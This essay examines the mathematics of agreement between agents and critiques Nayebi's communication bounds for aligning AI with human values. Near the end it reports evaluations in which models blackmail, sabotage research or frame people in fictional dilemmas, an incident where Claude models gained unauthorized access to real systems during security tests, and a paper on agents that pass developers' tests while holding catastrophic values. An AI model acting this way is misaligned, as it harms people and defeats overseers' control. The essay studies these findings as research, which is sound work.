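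The guarantee is only probabilistic, with the probability taken over the shared prior. If the truth is something both agents consider extremely unlikely, they may disagree for much longer. Aaronson conjectured that guaranteeing agreement in every situation can take a number of bits proportional to how much the agents know.

### The gap between the bounds

Aaronson's best lower bound, of order log(1/ε), is far smaller than the upper bound. In his example, Alice holds a random whole number x between 1 and 2ⁿ, Bob holds another, y, and f = (x + y)/2^(n+1). To agree about f, each needs a rough idea of the other's number, and halving the uncertainty takes one bit. Aaronson shows that each must send at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is eight bits from each agent, while the upper bound is ten million messages. He left open whether any case requires 1/ε or 1/ε² bits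 whatever the agents do, and the question still appears to be unresolved.

Some of the gap arises because the agents take turns stating their expectations. Aaronson constructed a case where this takes almost 1/ε² messages. Alice and Bob each hold a long string of random signs, and f depends on the products x₁y₁, y₁x₂, x₂y₂ and so on. When Alice's stated expectation reveals x₁, Bob can work out x₁y₁, which moves his expectation away from hers. When his reply reveals y₁, she can work out y₁x₂, which moves hers away from his, and so each message settles one disagreement and creates another. They could instead send each other a few of their signs with gradually increasing noise, so that the disagreement gradually shrinks. That takes two messages, whose length depends only on δ.

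### Agents with limited computing power

A conversation of a thousand messages is impractical if each message takes billions of years to compute. If the agents' evidence consists of 10,000 bits, a Bayesian may have to average over 2^10,000 situations to compute one message. Aaronson therefore asked whether agents with limited computing power could imitate the conversation. He assumed that they can calculate f for any situation and can sample at random from the situations that either agent would consider possible before the conversation.

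An agent can estimate its expectation by averaging f over such samples, but the estimate will be slightly off. That is a problem if the exact expectation lies on the border between two messages, such as "medium" and "high". In Aaronson's solution, even perfect Bayesians add a little random noise to each number they send, which hides small errors.

To interpret a message from Bob, Alice has to sample many situations he might be in. For each of those, she has to sample many situations that he would think she might be in, and so on, with one level for every message in the conversation. If she draws K samples at each branch and there are R messages, she needs about K^R samples altogether.

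Even a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees all the evidence and the whole transcript, can hardly distinguish the imitation from a conversation between perfect Bayesians. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Aaronson calculates that ε = δ = 1/2 already requires more than 2^36,864 samples. At ε = δ = 0.1, his formula gives a number with about 30 billion digits. He conjectured that a better method could reduce the exponent to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²), which is still 1,000 when both tolerances are 0.1. He also left open whether every method must be slow.

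### Calibration instead of Bayesian reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by requiring less of the agents. In its example, a doctor and a machine learning model make predictions about a long series of patients. The model has learned from more cases, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record as data. For each patient, the model gives a prediction, the doctor responds with another, and they alternate until two successive predictions are within ε of each other. Both then observe the true outcome before moving on to the next patient.

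The doctor and the model must be conversation-calibrated, but neither needs a prior. The model is conversation-calibrated if, for every pair of numbers in every round, its prediction matches the fraction of patients with that pair who have the disease. For example, of the patients for whom the doctor has just said 0.4 and the model replies 0.7, 70% must turn out to have the disease. The doctor has to meet the matching condition. A Bayesian's predictions would have to be right on average given everything said so far, but conversation calibration depends only on the last two numbers.

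This is enough to recover Aaronson's bound. In the example, replacing 0.4 with 0.7 lowers the average squared error on those patients by 0.3², or 0.09. As long as more than a fraction δ of conversations are unresolved, each round lowers the squared error, averaged over all patients, by more than δε². The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. The conversation therefore ends within 1/(ε²δ) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the patients, or within 2/(ε²δ) rounds if the calibration is only approximate. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

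Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. The number of patients the method needs grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), an expression that appears in an exponent in Aaronson's simulation. Ignoring constant factors, that is still a billion patients when both tolerances are 0.1 and about 260,000 when both are 0.25. These figures are for the worst case, in which an adversary picks the patients.

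In another version, the doctor and the model name treatments instead of probabilities. They stop when each rates the other's choice as within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when both tolerances, ε and δ, are 0.1.

All of this depends on observing the true outcomes. Bayesians with a correct prior are calibrated automatically, but anyone else has to compare past predictions with what happened. A doctor usually learns eventually whether a patient had the disease. Feedback about values provides no such check. When a person and an AI system disagree about how good an answer is, they can collect more judgments, but no later observation reveals its true score.

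### Agreement without accuracy

Two agents can agree while both are badly informed. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give an example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Alice sees one random bit, Bob sees another, and each estimates the probability that the bits differ. Whatever they see, both estimate 1/2. They agree from the start, and stating their estimates teaches them nothing. If Alice had told Bob her bit instead, he would have known the answer.

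A person and an AI system could be in this situation. Suppose a plan will have one of two effects. Only the AI system knows which, and only the person knows which effect she wants. The plan will please her only if the two bits match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that exchanging estimates can lead to a different answer from pooling all the evidence, but that such cases are rare, because exact estimates reveal a lot about the evidence behind them. If Bob's bit were 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, Alice would say 0.51 after seeing a 0 and 0.49 after seeing a 1. Bob could then infer her bit and work out the answer. Allowing approximate agreement reduces the communication needed, but agents who only want to agree within 0.1 would stop before learning anything, because 0.49 and 0.51 are both close enough to Bob's 0.5.

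Frongillo and colleagues call an agent accurate if its estimate is close to what the two agents would believe after pooling their evidence. They prove that agreement implies accuracy when evidence has diminishing returns, meaning that Alice's evidence is worth less to someone who already has Bob's, and when this remains true after any partial exchange of information. They call this condition rectangle substitutes. The two-bit example violates it because Alice's bit is worthless to someone who doesn't know Bob's but removes all the remaining squared error for someone who does.

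Even under this condition, the two agents must agree very closely for their estimates to be accurate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, defines ε as an upper limit on one quarter of the mean squared gap between the two estimates. The mean squared distance between an agent's estimate and the pooled estimate is then at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee that an agent is typically within 0.1 of the pooled estimate, ε has to be 10⁻⁹, so the two estimates can typically differ by no more than about 0.00006. Getting that close with Aaronson's short messages takes on the order of a billion bits.

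Squared distance is also a poor measure of agreement about rare disasters. If Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and Bob puts it at 10⁻², the squared distance between them is only about 10⁻⁴, even though Bob thinks the catastrophe is 100 million times more likely. Frongillo and colleagues extend both Aaronson's bound and their own theorem to other measures, including KL divergence, under which this disagreement is large.

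*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the decisions that agents agree on. In one example, Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 99, and the task is to name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer earns almost one point, or slightly more if it is 00. Each of them considers all hundred answers equally likely, so both recommend 00 for the small bonus. They agree immediately, and exchanging more recommendations won't change their minds, but they are right only one time in a hundred. They could have been right every time if each had sent their number, which takes seven bits.

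Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement lasting if further recommendations can't change it. If scores are never negative and a conversation of c bits could achieve a certain expected score, lasting agreement guarantees at least that score divided by 2^(c/2). For a ten-bit conversation, the guarantee is 1/32 of the score.

Lasting agreement can also take a very long time to reach. Suppose Alice and Bob receive numbers from 1 to k that are either equal or one apart, and have to decide which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal one. They could settle the question by telling each other whether their numbers are odd or even. If they exchange only opinions, someone holding 1 or k will say "equal", because the other person's number could differ in only one direction. Anyone else will say "different", because it could differ in either direction. When both say "different", they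 rule out 1 and k, so 2 and k − 1 become the new ends and the same reasoning applies again. For k = 1,000,000, lasting agreement takes at least 31,000 rounds on average. This is consistent with Aaronson's theorem, because the agents give the same answer within two rounds, even though that agreement may not last.

A condition called weak learnability prevents these failures. It requires that whenever the best fixed decision scores well below perfect, at least one agent can improve on it using only their own evidence. Each round of recommendations then raises the expected score. If it rises by at least 0.02 per round while below 0.9, the agents reach 0.9 within 45 rounds. The two-bit example doesn't meet the condition, since neither agent alone can do better than guessing.

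Bedaywi and colleagues prove that under weak learnability a short conversation leading to a good decision always exists. They also show that whenever such a conversation exists, the agents can reach a good decision, provided they may say something other than what they currently recommend. Their method sorts each agent's possible observations into a limited number of categories and has the agents report only those categories. It runs in polynomial time, and the number of bits exchanged doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but that number can be exponential in the length of the shortest good conversation. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid this exponential dependence in general if the decisions have to be perfect.

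The method needs a known probability distribution over what both agents might observe, which is in effect a shared prior. Aaronson came to see this assumption as the main weakness of Aumann's theorem. A defender can argue that any difference between two people's priors must have a cause, such as a teacher or a friend, and that they shared a prior before it took effect. Aaronson replies that a five-year-old at Sunday school is acquiring a prior, rather than updating one over all possible religions. After showing that the agents need few messages to agree, he concluded that the common prior assumption is "fundamentally misguided" as an explanation of where disagreement comes from.

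## Agreement on many objectives without a shared prior

People and AI systems seldom start with the same prior, and they usually have more than one thing to agree about. Aaronson's analysis covers two or more agents but assumes a shared prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops that assumption and extends the analysis to many objectives. The paper gives lower bounds on the communication needed for agreement, along with an algorithm that establishes an upper bound, and describes the bounds as closely matching.

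### The framework

There are N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives. A task has D possible states, and each objective is a function f that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. When Nayebi maps this setup onto current practice, the objectives are qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and a state is a prompt plus a record of what the AI system did.

Suppose an AI assistant is about to email a document to someone. The action's score on the privacy objective depends on who the recipient is. The assistant and a human reviewer agree on the score for each possible recipient, but they have different priors about who the recipient is.

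| Recipient | Score | Reviewer's prior | Assistant's prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Customer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Journalist | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The prior distance, ν, is the sum of the absolute differences between the two priors. Here it is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The distance is 0 if the priors are identical and 2 if each agent rules out everything the other considers possible.

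As in Aumann's theorem, each agent may also have private evidence, and everyone knows everyone else's knowledge partition. The agents broadcast messages and revise their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expectations differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Without any evidence, the reviewer expects a score of 0.82 and the assistant expects 0.68. These differ by 0.14, so the two agree if ε is 0.15 but not if it is 0.1.

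The criterion also requires the AI systems to agree with one another. In a group of two people and 98 AI systems, 4,753 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two AI systems. The criterion doesn't require anyone to be right. Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement implies accuracy under certain conditions, but they assumed that the agents share a prior.

Nayebi presents the framework as a best case, because the agents are rational, honest and able to compute anything instantly. He argues that if agreement takes a lot of communication even for them, it must take more for real people and AI systems. The strength of this argument depends on how large the lower bounds are and which methods of communication they cover.

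### The general lower bound

Nayebi's Proposition 1 covers every possible method. It states that for some objectives, evidence and priors, the agents must exchange Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits.

Five objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01 give 5 × 100² × 6.64, or about 330,000 bits, if we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2. That is about 41 kilobytes, less than most photographs. A million objectives would take about 8 gigabytes. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of bits.

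This bound doesn't depend on D, so it becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large. Nayebi's example is a task in which every state needs its own objective. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, there are about 10³⁰ states and as many objectives.

### Adding up the cost over pairs

The proof is in the extended version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). It builds on Aaronson's example of two agents who each hold a random number and have to agree about the sum. Here, N agents each hold a random number, and f is proportional to the total. They all share a uniform prior, so the difficulty doesn't come from different priors. Any two of the agents, considered alone, need about log(1/ε) bits to agree. Nayebi adds this up over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the factor N².

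The sum is valid only if the bits that help one pair agree don't help any other pair. But agents in this framework broadcast their messages, so when one reveals the first few digits of her number, she moves closer to agreement with all N − 1 others at once.

Scale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, and let f be half their sum, as in the proof. Each of 100 agents broadcasts the first six binary digits of their number. After that, any two agents' expectations differ by at most 1/128, which is less than 0.01. This takes 600 bits per objective, or 3,000 for five objectives, instead of 330,000. In general, about N log(1/ε) bits per objective are enough.

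The proof's example also violates the framework's requirement that scores lie between 0 and 1, because half the sum of 100 such numbers can be as large as 50. Dividing by 50 fixes this and turns f into the average of the numbers. Each agent's own number can then move the average by at most 1/100, so the agents' expectations differ by at most 0.01 before they communicate. With a tolerance of 0.01, the 100 agents therefore need no communication.

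Even if each message reaches only one recipient and every copy is counted, the total number of bits grows like N² only if every pair of agents must hold its own conversation and nobody may use in one conversation what they learned in another. If all 100 agents send their six-bit numbers directly to each of the other 99, five objectives take 297,000 bits, which is close to Nayebi's figure. But each agent can instead send its number to a coordinator, who adds up the numbers and sends everyone the total, which fits in 13 bits. Five objectives then take about 9,400 bits.

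So the proof doesn't establish the N² factor. Proposition 1 requires only that some case need this much communication, so a different example might still prove it, but Nayebi doesn't give one. A factor of N is easy to prove when each message has one recipient. If f is one agent's number, each of the other N − 1 agents has to receive about log(1/ε) bits to estimate it. The factor M is also valid, provided that what the agents know about each objective is unrelated to what they know about the others. In a June 2026 talk, also called *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi still described the amount of communication as growing with the number of pairs.

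### The algorithm

To show that agents without a shared prior can agree at all, Nayebi gives an algorithm, which takes the objectives one at a time:

1. The agents take turns stating their expectations, in an order that carries the information to everyone. After each message, the listeners rule out any state in which the speaker would have said something else.
2. After each round, the agents check whether some single prior could have produced all their current beliefs. If there is no such prior, they keep talking.
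3. When they find one, they adopt it as their common prior and follow Aaronson's protocol until they agree within ε and δ.

In the email example, suppose the reviewer can tell whether the recipient works for the company, and the assistant can tell whether the address belongs to a journalist. The recipient is a customer. For the reviewer, that leaves a customer or a journalist, with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of a customer. For the assistant, it leaves a colleague or a customer, with odds of 5 to 3 in favor of a colleague.

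A prior with odds of 10 : 6 : 3 for colleague, customer and journalist fits both sets of beliefs, since 6 : 3 is 2 : 1 and 10 : 6 is 5 : 3. The agents started with different priors, but nobody could tell this from their current beliefs. They can adopt 10 : 6 : 3 and go straight to step 3. The reviewer states her expectation, 0.4. She would have said 1 if the recipient were a colleague, so the assistant concludes that the recipient is a customer and moves from 0.85 to 0.6. When the assistant says 0.6, the reviewer rules out a journalist and moves to 0.6 too.

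By Theorem 1, the algorithm needs O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages. The MN²D term bounds the messages needed to find a common prior. An agent can divide D states into at most D groups, so each agent's partition can split at most D − 1 times. The N agents' partitions can therefore split fewer than ND times in total. If the agents can only talk to their neighbours in a ring, it may take about N messages to cause one split. This gives O(N²D) messages for each objective and O(MN²D) for all M objectives.

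The other term is the number of messages Aaronson's protocol needs, which Nayebi puts at about N³/(ε²δ²) per objective for agents on a ring. Every pair of agents must agree on every objective at once, so Nayebi divides the permitted failure probability δ by N²M. Because δ is squared, this multiplies the number of messages by N⁴M². Aaronson's bound for two agents has δ in the denominator instead of δ², so these exponents are probably higher than they need to be.

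The argument that the algorithm always finishes has a gap. Nayebi assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon hear a surprising message that lets them rule something out. This is true if they share a prior, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose neither the reviewer nor the assistant has any private evidence. She says 0.82 and the assistant says 0.68, and each could have predicted the other's answer from the priors alone. Neither learns anything, and no single prior fits both sets of beliefs, so they repeat the same two numbers forever and never agree if ε is 0.1.

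Any algorithm that relies on honest conversation has this problem, because agents with no evidence have nothing to tell each other that would change a Bayesian's mind. Theorem 1 therefore needs an additional condition on what the agents know. It would be enough if their combined evidence identified the state and they could share the evidence itself, not just their expectations.

### What different priors add to the cost

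Two of Nayebi's lower bounds depend on the prior distance ν, and both apply only to certain protocols. Proposition 2 gives a bound of Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits for "smooth" protocols, in which the agents' beliefs end up closer together than they began. The ν term can at most double this bound when ε is 1/2 or less, because log(1/ε) is then at least 1 and Proposition 2 assumes that ν is at most 1. Ω notation ignores factors of two, so the term doesn't change the asymptotic bound in that range, though Nayebi calls the result a strict improvement.

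Proposition 3 is the important one because its bound depends on the number of states. It gives a lower bound of Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits for agents who meet two conditions.

One condition limits how much a message can reveal. A message of b bits may be at most β^b times as likely in one state as in another, for some fixed β. If β is 3, a single bit can change the odds between two states by at most a factor of three. Nayebi considers this realistic because people usually change their minds gradually, but it excludes plain statements of fact. In the parcel example, Bob's estimate of 1/3 ruled out week 4 completely, which no message meeting this condition could do.

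The other condition is that the agents first establish a common prior through the "canonical equalities", which the game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet described in 2012. These require that if the agents' beliefs connect two states by more than one route, the odds calculated along each route are the same. For instance, when the reviewer and the assistant have no evidence, her odds of a colleague against a customer are 7 to 2 and the assistant's are 5 to 3. The odds along the two routes differ, so no common prior exists.

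Proposition 3 assumes, however, that there is exactly one route between any two states. This holds when the reviewer and the assistant have evidence. The assistant's beliefs connect colleague to customer, the reviewer's connect customer to journalist, and no second route could give different odds. As long as nobody assigns a state zero probability, a common prior then fits the agents' beliefs before anyone speaks. Dν can then measure only the communication needed to learn each other's odds, one link at a time. The proof in Nayebi doesn't specify an objective for this part of the bound, so it doesn't show that the agents must learn those odds to agree about any particular objective. The assistant could interpret the reviewer's 0.4 without knowing her odds, because it only had to know that she would have said 1 about a colleague.

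The agents can also agree with far less communication by telling each other what they know. Everyone knows which groups of states make up each agent's partition, and each partition has at most D groups, so an agent can name the group containing the true state in log₂ D bits. When exactly one route connects any two states, the combined evidence of all the agents always identifies the true state, so they agree exactly. For five objectives, three agents and states with 100 yes-or-no features, this takes 5 × 3 × 100 = 1,500 bits, whereas Proposition 3 with ν = 0.4 gives about 2 × 10³¹.

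The limit on what a message can reveal makes little difference. If each bit is correct only three times out of four, it changes the odds by a factor of three, which β = 3 allows. With an error-correcting code, the agents can still convey their evidence almost perfectly using several times as many bits. So the need for communication proportional to D comes from going through the canonical equalities, and agents who are free to choose their method can avoid it.

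The framework is meant to be a best case. Its agents can compress everything they know about a situation into a hundred bits that a listener can decode, which real people can't do.

### How closely the bounds match

The table compares the bounds for five objectives and three agents, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.4. It omits the constants.

| Result | Methods covered | Formula | D = 1,000 | D = 2¹⁰⁰ |
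| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition 1 | All | MN² log(1/ε) | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Proposition 2 | Smooth protocols | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | 320 bits | 320 bits |
| Proposition 3 | Canonical equalities, limited messages | MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] | 18,000 bits | 2 × 10³¹ bits |
| Theorem 1 (upper bound) | Nayebi's algorithm | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) | 2.7 × 10¹¹ messages | 6 × 10³¹ messages |

The general lower bound is about 300 bits, while Aaronson's protocol alone contributes 2.7 × 10¹¹ messages to the upper bound, a number almost a billion times larger. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap, because Proposition 4 shows that the upper bound still holds, up to a constant, with two-bit messages like Aaronson's.

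Requiring more precision widens the gap between the bounds. With ε = 0.0001, the general lower bound rises to about 600 bits and the upper bound rises to 2.7 × 10¹⁵ messages.

Nayebi calls the bounds in Theorem 1 and Proposition 3 "closely matching". Both contain MN²D, apart from the factor ν, so they grow at the same rate as the number of states increases and everything else stays fixed. Nayebi describes the rest of the upper bound as an additive polynomial term, but in this example that term is the larger part of the bound until D exceeds six billion. Because of ν, the terms containing D also differ by a factor of 1,000 if the priors differ by only 0.001. In the 2026 talk, Nayebi restricts the claim to canonical protocols and says that the bounds match up to additive factors, which is more accurate than calling the general problem nearly solved.

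Nobody knows how many bits agreement requires when any method is allowed. The number could be anywhere between the two bounds, and it is at most about MN log D when the agents can simply state their evidence.

### Agents with limited computing power

So far the agents could compute anything instantly. In Theorem 2, they can only work out the score of a given state and draw random states from any agent's prior. The theorem allows for people being slower than AI systems at each of these operations, but this matters very little compared with how many times the operations must be repeated.

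The agents imitate perfect Bayesians by nested sampling, as in Aaronson's simulation, which Nayebi extends to many objectives and separate priors. Finding a common prior takes time exponential in N²D, and reaching agreement after that takes time exponential in M²N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Corollary 1 adds Aaronson's requirement that a referee can hardly distinguish the agents' conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The parameter ρ sets how much the two conversations may differ. Nayebi calculates that two agents with one objective and a shared prior would have to sample or score states about 10^(10^13) times, even with ε, δ and ρ all set to the very generous value of 1/2. That number has about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has 80.

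This figure is the cost of one simulation method according to one upper bound. It doesn't show that agreement needs anything like it.

Much of this number's size comes from generous allowances in the formula. The number of digits grows with the cube of the number of messages the agents might exchange, and for these tolerances Nayebi's formula allows for 18,432 messages. Aaronson's bound for two perfect Bayesians, 1/(δε²), allows for only 8. The 18,432 includes a factor of N⁷. Most of that factor covers agents arranged in a ring and the need for many pairs to agree at once, even though two agents form only one pair.

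With a shared prior, the formula doesn't depend on the number of states either. So it gives the same 19 trillion digits for the email example if the reviewer and the assistant share the prior 10 : 6 : 3 from the start, even though they can settle that case with two messages and some arithmetic. In general, agents who have a table of everyone's probabilities can compute each message by going through all D states, which takes each agent time proportional to D. The exponential running time arises because Nayebi's agents have no such table and can learn about probabilities only by sampling.

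Agents who can describe their evidence may not need a table of 2¹⁰⁰ states, which no one could store. If two agents have 10,000 bits of evidence each, and the combined evidence identifies the state, they can exchange all 20,000 bits and then compute the score once. Nayebi's Proposition 5 gives a lower bound for limited agents, but it covers only methods that use this kind of sampling and relies on extremely rare states.

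Agents also don't have to imitate perfect Bayesians to agree. In Collina and colleagues' work, the calibrated doctor and model match Aaronson's bound on the number of messages with an efficient method and no priors, although they have to observe what happens to their patients.

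## From agreement bounds to limits on learning values

Nayebi's theorems are about agents who have to agree, while developers want AI systems to learn what people value. A lower bound on agreement applies to learning only if every successful learner would also bring about agreement. This is true under certain conditions, but the resulting limit is on the whole exchange between person and learner, which includes more than the person's feedback.

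### Turning a learner into a conversation

In Nayebi's framework, every agent can work out the score of any state, and the agents differ only in their beliefs about which state they are in. To model unknown values, we have to include the person's standards in the state. Suppose an assistant has to predict how Maria would score an email for privacy. The state then includes both the facts about the email and Maria's standards, and only Maria has evidence about her standards. Nayebi fits cooperative inverse reinforcement learning into the framework by treating the human and robot's shared reward as the objective.

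The reduction has four steps:

1. Suppose a learner can ask n yes-or-no questions, after which its expectation of Maria's score is within ε of her own judgment with probability greater than 1 − δ.
2. By definition, Maria and the learner now agree within ε and δ.
3. The questions and answers therefore make up a conversation that reaches agreement. If the questions take q bits altogether, the conversation takes q + n bits.
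4. Let C be the communication complexity of agreement. No conversation can do it in fewer than C bits, so q + n ≥ C.

This inequality sets a minimum for the total number of bits in the questions and replies, and in RLHF the questions are far longer than the replies. A person who compares two 300-word answers reads about 7,000 bits, even after good compression, and replies with one bit. If C is a million, 143 such questions contain enough bits to satisfy the inequality, so it can't rule out learning from 143 replies.

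If Maria can predict each question from her earlier replies, we don't need to count the question bits, so n ≥ C. This is the case, for instance, when the learner follows a program they both know and has no private information.

The counting argument from the heating dial gives a cleaner limit, since n yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. Suppose Maria has five unrelated standards, each a number from 0 to 1, and the learner must get all of them to within 0.01. It has to distinguish 50 intervals for each number, which gives 312.5 million combinations and takes at least 29 replies. Repeated halving needs six replies per number, or 30 in total. The limit applies to the feedback itself, however long the questions are, and doesn't depend on any theorem about agreement.

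A learner can also be good enough without agreeing with Maria. If a reward model scores every answer 0.3 higher than she does, it still ranks them all correctly, and training on it gives the same result as training on her scores. Its scores are never within 0.1 of hers, so the agreement bound doesn't apply to it.

### Cheap agreement without cheap learning

The reduction doesn't work in reverse, because something that can be conveyed in a short conversation may take many comparisons to learn. Suppose a database holds a million addresses, and Maria never wants the assistant to write to one particular address. She can identify it in 20 bits by giving its number. But if the assistant can only show her two addresses at a time and ask which is the better recipient, it may need half a million comparisons to find that address, even if she can answer "no difference".

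Agents can also reach agreement without learning. If Maria scores a plan at 0.2 and the assistant scores it at 0.8, they agree if the assistant lowers its score to 0.2, but also if it persuades her to raise hers to 0.8. Ideal agents change their minds only because of evidence, but real people sometimes give in because they are tired or flattered. Two agents can also agree because neither knows anything relevant, like the pair who each saw one random bit and both answered 1/2.

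Even genuine agreement may not be enough for safety, because the criterion allows a small probability of serious disagreement. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose values match people's in all but a small fraction of states. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches.

| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
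| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

If all four states start out equally likely, one of their models of optimization makes the probability of each state proportional to e^(kv), where v is the agent's value for that state and k measures the agent's power. The expected human value falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and to less than 0.01 at k = 50, when a crash is almost certain.

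Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, a single wrong state is enough to allow a catastrophic agent. The proof shows that such an agent could pass the developers' test, but not how often training would produce one. The harm also depends on how hard the agent optimizes. But if safety requires more than agreement, a lower bound on the resources needed for agreement may understate those needed for safety.

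### The argument that "all human values" are out of reach

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", even for ideal agents. To get from the theorems to that conclusion, one needs five premises:

1. Feedback is a form of communication.
2. For some objectives and priors, agreement takes a great many bits.
3. Human values resemble those objectives, because there are very many of them and they are largely independent.
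4. The bits have to come from people's feedback.
5. Ideal agents are the best case, so real people and AI systems need at least as many bits.

Feedback is communication. Nayebi counts preferences between pairs of answers, ratings on a scale and safety flags as messages, and each carries some number of bits. A written explanation carries more, perhaps a hundred bits per sentence.

Some objectives also take a lot of feedback to learn, but the amount becomes prohibitive only when there are extremely many of them. By the count used for Maria's standards, each independent objective takes about 5.6 bits at a tolerance of 0.01, so a million objectives would take about 5.6 million yes-or-no replies. At one reply a minute, 47 people working full time could supply them in a year, and a large AI company could easily afford to pay for this. Learning becomes infeasible in Nayebi's extreme example, where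 each of 10³⁰ states needs its own objective.

Nayebi calls the framework a best case, and its agents are ideal. But the objectives are a worst case, since the theorem shows only that some objectives and priors require this much communication. Real people communicate less efficiently than ideal agents, but their values may be much easier to convey than those in the proof. The argument therefore depends mostly on what human values are like.

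### Whether human values are many and unrelated

Judgments about a huge number of states can have a short description. For example, 100 yes-or-no features can describe about 10³⁰ states. Suppose Maria scores each state by adding up the weights of the features present, where each weight is between −1 and 1. If the assistant has every weight to within 0.0001, its total is within 0.01 of hers in every state. She can send the weights in 1,400 bits. Some features may also interact, as when privacy matters more because the recipient is a journalist. If she adds a weight for every pair of features, she needs about 12 kilobytes for the same accuracy.

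Nayebi warns about "an exponentially large or high-entropy set of human values". The condition that matters is high entropy, which means roughly that the values have no short description. An exponentially large set of values can still be conveyed briefly, as Maria's can.

The brain's physical storage capacity also limits how much entropy anyone's values can have. A human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses. At ten bits each, that is 10¹⁶ bits per brain, and less than 10²⁶ bits for all eight billion people. Independent scores for 10³⁰ states would need more bits than that, so no person has such values, and neither does humanity as a whole.

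Human values may still be complex. A description of a billion bits would be far smaller than a brain, but people would need more than 8,000 working years to supply it at one reply a minute. Somewhere between a thousand bits and 10¹⁶ the task becomes impractical, and the agreement bounds don't help locate human values in that range. A short description may also be hard to find, since fitting even a simple rule to inconsistent labels can be NP-hard.

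### How far value training carries over

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about how independent values are across situations. If every situation needed its own bits of information, training a model on one kind of situation would not improve its behaviour in another.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this by training Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. It then measured how often the model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

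| Added training data | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI system behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times its size, although the AI system in those conversations never faced a dilemma or acted on its own. The model trained on the advice data also did best in a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the main test lowered the score on that test without a similar improvement elsewhere.

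People supplied very little of this data directly. Claude wrote the conversations, then revised its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without the revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A modest amount of human writing, expanded by a model, changed behaviour in situations the writing did not cover.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames poor operational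 security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

A model may generalize poorly because human values consist of many unrelated pieces, or because it learned a narrower rule than its trainers intended. The experiments with dilemmas favour the second explanation in at least one case. Kutasov and colleagues held the values and the test fixed and changed only the training examples. Misbehaviour fell to 15% with one set of examples and to 3% with another of about the same size, a difference that the independence of human values can't explain.

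But these tests concern blackmail and sabotage, which nearly everyone condemns for similar reasons. Success on them shows that some values come in clusters. It gives little evidence about how many clusters there are, or whether finer judgments about privacy or tact would carry over as well.

### Whether pretraining supplies the bits

A language model learns to predict a huge body of text during pretraining, before it receives any feedback. Much of that text is about what people want, approve of and regret. One reader of Nayebi's work objected that even if human values are large, complex and fragile, a model may be able to deduce almost all of them from this text. Feedback would then only have to point to the right part of what the model has already learned.

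Nayebi replied that pretraining doesn't evade the lower bound. A pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and Nayebi argued that the model must already have resolved the same ambiguity during pretraining to construct it. The bound therefore applies at whatever stage the model acquires the bits. The reader agreed, but answered that 30 trillion tokens contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others.

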